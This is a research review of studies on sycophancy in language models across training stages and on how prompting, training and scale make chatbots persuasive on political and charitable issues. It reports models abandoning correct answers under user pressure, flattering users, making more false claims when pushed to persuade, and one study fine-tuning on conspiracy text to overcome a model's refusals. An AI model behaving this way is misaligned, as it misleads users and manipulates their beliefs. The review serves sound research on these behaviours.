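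The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which answer is right, but it made every model more likely to choose B. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. In base models, an unreliable stranger's claim that the answer was B had about the same effect as this mention.

This result favours the architecture view more than any other in these studies. A letter in the context makes the same letter more likely in the reply, which looks like a direct effect of generating text from earlier text. But a network probably has to learn to repeat the letter. In most writing, a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again, so pretraining rewards a model for predicting repetition. Text in which somebody says the answer is B presumably also usually goes on to treat B as the answer.

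Gupta and colleagues reported that base models rarely gave way to cues, but the models' internal activity seems to register an explicit suggestion even when their answer doesn't change. The researchers tested whether activity in a base model could predict which questions its released version would later get wrong because of a cue. They also made the prediction with the cue removed, in case those questions were merely harder. When the cue was a suggested answer, including it improved the prediction by 0.17 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For five other kinds of cue, the average improvement was only 0.03.

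### Giving way when the user objects

In capitulation, unlike deference, the model abandons an answer it has already given. Yao and colleagues measured this by letting each model answer and then replying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. OLMo-2's base model stopped producing usable answers after this reply, so the comparison uses three base models.

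The three base models mostly kept their answers. The researchers divided each model's right answers into fifths by firmness, and the base models gave up at most 20 per cent of the answers in each fifth, except in the two least firm fifths for Qwen2.5. The post-trained models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and between 6 and 52 per cent of their firmest. Every post-trained model gave up answers more often than its base model did at the same level of firmness.

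The evidence points to post-training as the source of sycophancy, but not to preference optimisation in particular. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) capitulated most often, and preference optimisation then reduced the capitulation rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose with each stage after SFT.

Post-trained models changed their answers much more often when the follow-up message named an alternative. When it said "I think the answer is B", they switched to B on 61 to 100 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12 to 52 per cent when the same sentence came before the question. All the post-trained versions of OLMo-2 gave up every one of their firmest answers. A model that gives up a near certainty as readily as a guess is hardly weighing evidence. But post-training need not produce indiscriminate agreement. One released model,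 Qwen2.5 Instruct, did take its own certainty into account and kept about three quarters of its firmest answers, more than its base model did.

All of this evidence comes from two-turn exchanges with single-letter answers. Models that reason in writing before answering may behave differently. A small trial by Gupta and colleagues suggested that the internal patterns behind flips are much weaker when models do this.

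### Why some base models give way so easily

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding that base models hold firm. The researchers tested successive versions of three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. In one test they asked questions about mathematics and medicine and challenged each right answer with a series of rebuttals. The base models switched to a wrong answer in 59 to 78 per cent of cases, more often than after SFT.

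The wording of the test probably explains most of the difference. Every rebuttal named a wrong answer, and some supported it with an invented argument or a fake citation. Half of the rebuttals came before the model had given an answer in that exchange, so they measured deference, which is common in base models. In the other half, the prompt for base models ended with the heading "Revised Answer:", which a program that continues text will naturally follow with a revised answer.

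Both studies include the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, because Tülu 3 is built on it. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, it gave way to 59 per cent of rebuttals. In those by Yao and colleagues, it switched about half the time when the user named another answer, and no more than a fifth of the time when the user merely objected. How sycophantic the same model appears therefore depends on whether the objection supplies something to agree with.

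Even this may not hold for every base model. Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and others in which base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers when merely challenged.

### How much preference optimisation adds

Yang and colleagues also ran two tests with questions that have no factual answer. In the opinion test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks the model which side of an argument it takes, so a score of 50 per cent would be neutral. In the social test, a user asks for personal advice, and the score is how often the reply comforts the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a questionable premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage.

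| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
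| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

In all nine cases, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92 per cent of the score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in four cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one.

The social test shows the clearest jump at SFT. When asked for open-ended advice, the base models comforted the user in 37 to 47 per cent of their coherent replies. After SFT, the same models did so in 65 to 84 per cent of replies. People who answered the same questions did so 19 per cent of the time. The figures for base models are uncertain because the researchers had to exclude more than half of the replies as incoherent.

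The 92 per cent figure understates how much preference optimisation sometimes mattered, because it attributes to SFT sycophancy that the base model already had. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 rose by 12.7 points during SFT and by another 7.2 during preference optimisation, more than a third of the total increase. OLMo 3's largest rise on that test, 11.7 points, came after both stages, during reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check.

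Yang and colleagues then looked for the cause in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers and measured how strongly examples from each stage produced it. SFT examples and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. For each model, the four highest-scoring datasets were all from SFT.

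The measure seems rather crude. Tülu 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of mathematics problems about imaginary people, and a typical problem is to work out how much a father will spend taking his three children to a swimming pool. The high score seems to reflect a cheerful tone more than flattery. The preferred responses also scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so the raters still favoured the pattern.

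Preference optimisation may also have contributed indirectly. Stronger models that had themselves been through preference optimisation wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data. If they had learned to please raters, a new model could pick up the habit by imitating them, even if humans never rated its own answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check whether this happened, because the stronger models' training data are secret.

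### Before post-training begins

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tracked sycophancy through pretraining. They tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, 504 of them from partway through pretraining. In each test, the model read a short account of something a person had done and had to judge it wrong or acceptable. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so that every version had the same answer to defend, and ran each account with both verdicts.

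The user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark about looking at the question again. The neutral remark matters because many models change their verdict for no good reason, especially early in training. Capitulation is the extra switching that the opposite opinion causes:

capitulation = P(switch | opposite opinion) − P(switch | neutral remark)

A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference, and a score near 1 means the model switches only when the user disagrees.

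In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation jumped from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. The jump came when the developers began mid-training, a late part of pretraining with more selective data, which in this case included instructions and responses. Before the jump, the model switched after 46 per cent of neutral remarks. Soon afterwards, it switched after only 22 per cent of neutral remarks but around 90 per cent of opposite opinions. It seems to have learned to go along with the user's opinion while learning to follow a conversation. Deference to an opinion placed in the original question hardly changed over the same steps, which is another reason to treat deference and capitulation separately.

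K2-Horizon 3.7B, by contrast, capitulated from the first saved version Huang and Cai could test, and showed no lasting trend across the 53 versions from pretraining and mid-training. Apertus v1 8B's score stayed low throughout pretraining and was 0.10 in the finished base model, then rose to 0.27 after SFT. Its pretraining text included some instruction-style material, so such material does not always produce the jump seen in OLMo-3.

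Most of the lineages capitulated to some extent before post-training. Post-training then changed the capitulation score by a median of 0.11, raising it in some lineages and lowering it in others. The developers of OLMo-3 7B trained two kinds of assistant from the same base model, and capitulation fell in the ordinary assistant but rose in the one designed to reason at length.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that capitulation is mainly a product of post-training, but the tests differ in important ways. Yao and colleagues counted only correct answers that the model had given itself. Huang and Cai supplied the model's initial verdict, and half of the time it was the opposite of the one the model would have given, so some of the switching was a return to the model's own verdict. In their main score, the user also states an opinion, which is the kind of pressure that changed base models'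 answers in other studies. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", OLMo-3 7B switched barely more often than after the neutral remark.

The results for OLMo-3 also make the term "base model" less clear than it sounds, because a model can be trained on many instructions and responses before its developers declare pretraining finished. Qwen2.5 may be another example. It was the only model for which Gupta and colleagues found more flips in the base version (about 5,600) than in the released one (about 3,700). Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter the pretraining text and write some of it, which Gupta and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation but could not test.

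### Models from one base that yield on different questions

Models trained from the same base can differ greatly in how much a user's opinion sways them on a particular case, a difference that average scores conceal. Hermes-3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base. In one account that Huang and Cai used, a person bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Hermes-3 abandoned the verdict on this account 12 per cent of the time after a neutral remark and 94 per cent of the time after the user gave an opposite opinion. For Meta's model, the figures were 49 and 60 per cent.

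To see whether this was typical, Huang and Cai tried to predict the questions on which each released model would be most sensitive to pressure. They started with an earlier version's behaviour without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error disappeared when they added that version's behaviour under pressure. For Tülu-3 8B, adding data from its own version after preference optimisation removed 85 per cent of the remaining error. Data from a model that other developers had trained from the same base removed only 19 per cent. Data from the base models removed at most 15 per cent for the six released models in this comparison.

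The exceptions were five versions of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT. For these, the base model removed between 33 and 94 per cent of the error in a similar test. Most of the rearrangement therefore seems to happen during SFT and preference optimisation.

Huang and Cai listed the 20 per cent of questions on which Tülu-3 70B was most sensitive. Of the questions on the same list for an earlier version of the model, 90 per cent were also on this one. For another chatbot made from the same base, the overlap was about half, and for a random list it would have been 20 per cent. This matters to anyone who checks models for sycophancy, because two chatbots made from one base may have similar average scores and still mislead their users about different things.

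Sibling models share their architecture and pretraining, so neither of these can explain why one gives way about the peanuts and the other mostly does not. The difference must come from what happened after pretraining.

### What would isolate the architecture

All the models in these studies are transformers, networks in which the calculation for each new token can draw on all the earlier ones. If this architecture produces some sycophancy by itself, the best candidate is a pull towards whatever the prompt mentions or claims, which Yao and colleagues found in every base model they tested. But these models also learned from broadly similar text, much of it from the web, so a trait they all share could come from either the architecture or the text.

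Changes within a single lineage are easier to interpret than differences between lineages. OLMo-3's architecture was the same before and after the jump from 0.24 to 0.59, so something in its training must have caused the jump. The new instruction data are the most likely cause, although other things about the training changed at the same point. Huang and Cai note that data, objectives, length of training and size all vary together between lineages, so their results show when a change happened but not which factor caused it.

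Researchers could test the effect of architecture directly by training networks of different designs on the same text in the same order, then giving them identical post-training. One could be a transformer and another a recurrent network, which carries forward a running summary of what it has read. The researchers would repeat the procedure from several random starting points to learn how much the results vary by chance, and compare the push on the two designs at equal gaps. A consistent difference would be an effect of architecture. None of these five studies does this, and it would be expensive. It also wouldn't test every claim in the architecture view, since both networks would still be single generative components.

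The opposite experiment would keep the architecture and change the training text. Researchers could edit the pretraining data so that an answer someone states in the text is right no more often than any other option, and the passage doesn't go on to adopt it. If a network trained on that text ignored the remark "I think the answer is B", then deference would be learned from ordinary writing. If the network still moved towards B, the architecture would be a much more plausible cause.

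## What makes a model that is told to persuade more persuasive

Most tests of sycophancy involve no human readers, but testing what makes a model persuasive requires measuring people's opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to vary the possible causes separately. The study covered 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. *Science* published it on 4 December 2025 (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*).

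### How the experiments worked

Each participant rated her agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade her, and then rated her agreement again. The conversation could run from 2 to 10 turns and lasted nine minutes on average. Each participant was randomly assigned a model, the persuasion strategy described in its prompt, and whether it received information about her.

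The persuasive effect is the average final rating of the people who talked to a persuading model, minus the average of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If those averages were 59 and 50, the effect would be 9 points, close to the average of 9.4 that the researchers found.

In these experiments, every model that discussed the issue with participants had been told to persuade them. The results can therefore show what makes deliberate persuasion more or less successful, but not whether a chatbot influences someone who simply asks it about cash grants. The same limit applies to the other persuasion experiments in this section.

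### The levers compared

The table gives the difference that each change made to the persuasive effect, in percentage points.

| Change | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | +3.60 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 | GPT-4o as of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o | a 200-word message by GPT-4o | +2.94 |
| A reward model chooses each reply (open models) | no such choice | +2.32 |
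| Prompt to supply facts and evidence | prompt to "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.26 (10.60 against 8.34) |
| Ten times the computation in pretraining | the smaller amount | +1.59 |
| Information about the user | no information | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues (open models) | no such fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) |

Conversation was 41 per cent more persuasive than a single message with GPT-4o and 52 per cent more persuasive with GPT-4.5, which implies that a single message from either model moved readers by about 7 points. Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on the model's ability to answer the reader's objections.

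The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be equal in scale and to differ only in their post-training. The 3.50-point difference between them shows that post-training can matter a great deal, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details, so we can't tell which part of it mattered.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the person reading it. At each turn, an open model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They class the method as post-training, but it doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies. The separately trained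 reward model chooses among those replies, so the gain comes partly from training and partly from the design of the system around the model.

For commercial models, the same method added only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model is choosing among replies that differ less.

Many people have worried that chatbots will persuade by tailoring arguments to each person, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring added less than one point with each of the three methods they tried. They put the participant's initial rating and her reasons for it in the prompt, fine-tuned models on dialogues that included such details, and gave the reward model her age, party and other characteristics. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports mixed results for charity appeals. Personalised messages raised more money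 than generic ones in one experiment but not in another, and messages tailored to a different sort of person from the reader did worse than generic ones.

An experiment by Salvi and others produced a much larger figure. GPT-4 with personal information about people had 81 per cent higher odds of persuading them than human persuaders without that information. This figure combines the effect of personalisation with the difference between GPT-4 and a human.

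### Why the figures do not add up to a total

The differences in the table add up to about 13 points, counting conversation once. That is more than the average effect of 9.4 points, so they can't be shares of that effect.

Each figure depends on an arbitrary choice of comparison. Ten times the computation adds 1.59 points and a hundred times adds about 3.2, so choosing the larger step doubles the contribution of scale. The 3.50 points for post-training come from comparing two versions of one product, and two other versions would have given a different number.

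These factors also affect one another. Asking for facts and evidence made more difference to GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o than to the older GPT-4o, and the reward model helped open models more than commercial ones. The effect was 15.9 points in the 500 conversations that a statistical model picked out as having the most favourable combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation. It was 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed, so the effect also depends on what the user already believes.

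### Why scale is not architecture

The figure for scale may look like a measure of what architecture contributes, but it isn't one. Scale here means the amount of computation used in pretraining. For the open models, the researchers' figures follow a simple formula:

computation = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training compute cannot separate the effects of architecture and training, because it multiplies the number of weights, which is part of a model's architecture, by the amount of text, which is part of its training. Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Qwen1.5 32B has four times as many weights but learned from only 4 trillion tokens, which gives almost the same total, 7.7 × 10²³.

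To keep differences in post-training from distorting the comparison, the researchers gave a set of open models identical training for conversation. Among these models, ten times the computation added 1.83 points. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, it added 0.32 points, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.51) or Grok 3 (9.05), although those two models are probably much larger.

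All 19 models write their replies with a single generative component, so the experiments cannot measure how much of their influence comes from that design. But their influence varied by several points, which is strong evidence that the design alone does not determine how much influence a model has.

### Facts and their accuracy

The methods that increased persuasion most also led models to make more factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and professional fact-checkers obtained similar counts on a sample. Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded more people, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for an estimated 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and 75 per cent among the companies' own models. Prompts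 based on well-known psychological techniques, such as appealing to listeners' moral values or asking about their views before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

When models made more claims, they usually made more false ones. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81 per cent of claims as accurate. Prompting the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to give facts and evidence raised the number of claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to over 25, and lowered the accurate share from 78 to 62 per cent. Selection by the reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate. Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues made them about 5 percentage points more accurate but hardly more persuasive.

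Falsehood itself doesn't seem to persuade people. When told to invent information, Llama 3.1 405B made somewhat more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to recall 25 supporting facts may run out of good ones.

Supplying more facts doesn't necessarily make newer models more persuasive. Chen and colleagues tested the same prompt for facts and evidence on seven commercial models and found no overall gain. They measured the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so their figures aren't directly comparable with movements on a 100-point scale.

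| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt for facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The prompt almost halved GPT-5's effect. An earlier experiment in the same paper found a similar loss for GPT-4.1, so the result is less likely to be a fluke. Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Urging the person to take a concrete action had the strongest association with changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers had no detectable association. However, the change of opinion may have led to the urging, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest writing to a politician once the person has started to agree.

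Both studies found that an instruction's effect depends on the model. They disagree on whether asking for facts usually makes a model more persuasive, and the newer evidence gives no reason to expect that it will do so for an untested model.

### Training a model to persuade

In the *Levers* experiments, selecting replies with a reward model made models more persuasive, but fine-tuning them on successful dialogues did not. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite.

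The researchers started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which another developer had removed much of the tendency to refuse requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on text from conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from an Anthropic dataset. Lastly, they used a method related to DPO to train it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other. They saved a copy of the model after each stage.

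Each of 835 Americans then read texts on ten issues, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. Each participant's texts came from a single source, which was one of the three copies, GPT-4 or a set of neutral texts. The models tailored their texts to the reader's profile. The table gives the average change of opinion on the study's own scale.

| Source of the texts | Average change |
|---|---|
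| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
| Conspiracy training, then persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| The same, then preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments added 0.30 standard deviations, a moderate gain, and preference optimisation added 0.03. The three copies have the same architecture, so this is further evidence that training changes the size of the influence. The system prompt also differed between the stages of fine-tuning, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training. With one prompt, the model was told to give a truthful opinion, and with the other, to write a more persuasive version of the user's text.

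Fine-tuning may have helped here and not in the larger study because the models started with different abilities. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already hold a persuasive conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned one that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites and had more room to improve.

The preference optimisation result is less of a contradiction than it seems, because its training pairs came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning and so offered little new information. With about 175 people in each group, the effect could also plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the result doesn't rule out a useful gain.

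The oddest result is that GPT-4's tailored texts moved readers no more than neutral ones did, although single messages by GPT-4o had an effect of about 7 points in the *Levers* experiments. Dalmiere and colleagues did not register their plan in advance, and the effects of training varied with readers' initial opinions. The comparison between stages is more informative than the absolute figures.

### Models against people

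*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that models were about as persuasive as humans, who did change people's minds. It combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09.

The 12 results behind the average differ a good deal, and about three quarters of the variation between them is more than chance would produce. The type of model, the subject and the format (conversation or single message) together accounted for 82 per cent of the differences between studies. In that analysis, the models did comparatively better in conversation, which fits the *Levers* result. But Hölbling and colleagues warn that they were fitting several factors to only 12 numbers, and format made no significant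 difference when they examined it alone.

Their search ended in May 2025, and seven of the 12 comparisons used single messages, mostly written by GPT-3 or closely related models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in live conversations against people with strong reasons to do well. British participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a program. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were given the prompt to use facts and evidence.

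| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect | Models' lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment, and the others from a pooled analysis.)

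The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the models' average.

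This result differs from the meta-analysis's finding. The most likely reasons are the age of the models and the use of conversation. The result agrees with a prediction in the *Levers* study that models could surpass elite persuaders because they can produce so much information so quickly.

### Slowing the models down

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that explanation. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

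Participants rated the slowed models almost 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much people learned from them. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. This suggests that the loss of information mattered more than any loss of warmth, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so they cannot say how much each contributed.

Across the 13 human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were nearly as likely to suspect their partner of making things up when it hadn't as when it had. As in the *Levers* experiments, the quantity of information seems to matter more than its quality, at least when the prompt asks for facts.

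Slowing the models down is as informative about the wider dispute as the contest with the debaters. It removed about 30 per cent of their effect without changing their weights or the fact that a single component wrote each reply. Any company that runs a chatbot could impose the same limits. The remaining 70 per cent doesn't measure what architecture contributes, because the slowed models still had their training and their instructions to persuade.

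### From opinions to actions

A technique that changes opinions may do little to change behavior. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

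In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight prompts tested, the one telling the model to use facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition, but it increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model combine all the strategies increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. In the first experiment, which crossed five models with three kinds of prompt, there was almost no correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing.

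One reason may be that the two effects occurred mainly in different people. Opinions shifted most among participants who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from those who already did. A chatbot can therefore influence choices considerably by prompting people to act on beliefs they already hold, and ranking factors by their effect on opinion does not measure this influence.

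Models can also raise more money than professional fundraisers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers instructed the model to explain what a donation would achieve, so facts may still help when they are about the action itself.

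### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the *Levers* experiments retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating, made four and a half months later.

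The models' lead over people had thus shrunk to 1.5 points. A campaign that wanted a larger lasting change would probably have to persuade the same people repeatedly, but these experiments don't show whether further conversations would add to the effect or only restore what had faded.

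## Whether models that are not told to persuade still move users

Most people who consult a chatbot do not ask it to change their minds, and most companies do not tell it to persuade them. If a chatbot's influence is unavoidable, it should appear in these ordinary conversations too. Researchers can test this by giving some people a chatbot that has no instruction to persuade and comparing them with people who were not given one.

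Chatbots that are not told to persuade are still shaped by their training and a system prompt, so experiments with them cannot isolate the effect of architecture, but they can show whether ordinary chatbots all move users' beliefs in the same direction.

### A lean without an assigned stance

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the United Kingdom whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes and answered again. The rest, a control group, recorded a short audio message giving their views, so putting an opinion into words cannot by itself explain the results.

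Some participants talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to hold one of the two positions as long as it could defend it, and others talked to a version with no assigned position. None of the instructions mentioned persuasion. The table shows the average shift compared with the control group, where a minus sign means movement towards "not far enough".

| Position assigned to GPT-4o | Shift in opinion |
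|---|---|
| Feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| None | −0.37 |
| Feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |

The version with no position moved people in a feminist direction by about a third of a point. The margin of error runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.6 points in that direction, so the effect is probably real but could be very small. People who began by thinking that feminism had gone too far moved more, by about 0.12 points for each further point they started toward that view. Flattery would have left their views unchanged or strengthened them.

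Frantzi and colleagues stress that the model was much more effective on the feminist side than on the other, which is true relative to the control group. Relative to the version with no position, however, the feminist instruction moved opinion by 0.59 and the opposite one by 0.75. The lopsided result is roughly what we would expect if the model had a default lean and each instruction added to it or subtracted from it. The prompt also had a large effect, since the two instructions produced results 1.34 points apart, more than three times the default shift.

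The transcripts suggest that GPT-4o argued the feminist position better than the opposite one. It addressed the stated reasons of 83 per cent of the people who disagreed with it when it defended the feminist position, but only 24.5 per cent when it defended the opposite position, where it also hedged and changed the subject more often. Frantzi and colleagues think that training made the feminist position easier for the model to argue. They also allow that there may be fewer good, widely accepted arguments for the other position, in which case a human debater might have struggled too.

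The study covered only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Participants may also have felt some pressure to sound favourable to feminism after a long spoken conversation about it, and the researchers measured their opinions only immediately afterwards.

A written summary puts less social pressure on its reader. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read about two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919, and the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told either to write as a historian and teacher or to adopt liberal or conservative opinions taken from survey data. All the summaries were factually accurate. Readers then answered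 related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Source of the summaries | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 |

The design separates the framing a model supplies by default from the framing someone requests. GPT-4o's default summaries left readers 0.10 points more liberal than Wikipedia's did, about half the effect of the summaries it was asked to make liberal. Sycophancy cannot explain this shift, because the readers told the model nothing about themselves. In a further check, GPT-4o also tended to write liberal summaries of many similar events, even with a plainer prompt.

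Wikipedia is a sensible baseline but not a neutral one. The results would look the same if GPT-4o's summaries were perfectly balanced and Wikipedia's leaned slightly to the right. The effect of GPT-4o's default summaries was also too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a Bayesian analysis moderately favoured no effect within each group. Summaries with a requested liberal framing moved all three groups by similar amounts, while those with a requested conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

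Both experiments found that the model leaned in the same political direction by default, but both used GPT-4o, so they are evidence about only one model. A model with different training might have moved people the other way, or not at all.

### Advice that brings people closer together

A chatbot that doesn't favor any view could still reinforce whatever each user already thinks. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this by giving each of 1,500 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, most of which had real money at stake. The decisions included how much to invest in shares, how much of a small sum to give to a stranger, and how much tax somebody owed.

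Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. In some cases they then decided straight away. In others they first talked for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which had been instructed in the system prompt to have a friendly conversation and keep replies short. The remaining conversations used the same prompt plus one sentence instructing the model to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

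Even without that sentence, the chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of its arguments favoured the user's leaning and 38 per cent opposed it. In all 30 tasks, it also flattered users more than it criticised them.

To measure reinforcement, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who had leaned towards a higher answer with people who had leaned towards a lower one. Among those who decided without a chatbot, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After an ordinary chat, the high group chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than they would have otherwise, and the low group chose 0.10 higher. The gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth.

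Most researchers did not expect this result. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 of them, mainly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would drive the groups apart.

The most likely explanation is that people are more one-sided than the chatbot. Imagine a participant who leans towards buying shares and has thought of four reasons to buy and one not to. The chatbot gives her three reasons to buy, all of which she had already thought of, and two not to, one of which is new. Although the advice favours buying, she now has four reasons to buy and two not to, so she may sensibly buy a little less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest something like this, and also that people may have learned to discount a chatbot's praise.

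Random error could also draw the groups together, because someone near the end of a scale can only move inwards. This probably explains part of the effect, since the estimate fell to 0.13 when the researchers replaced people's choices in the three yes-or-no tasks with how sure they were. But random error would not make people more accurate, and on tasks with a correct answer, their mistakes shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after a chat.

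The extra sentence in the prompt raised the share of favourable arguments to 77 per cent. The gap between the groups was then only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chat, too little to distinguish from zero. If the effect follows a straight line through the two results, advice would start to push people apart once more than about 80 per cent of a chatbot's arguments favoured the user. Neither version was that one-sided on average. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models. All of them favoured the user's leaning, but less strongly than the version with the extra sentence.

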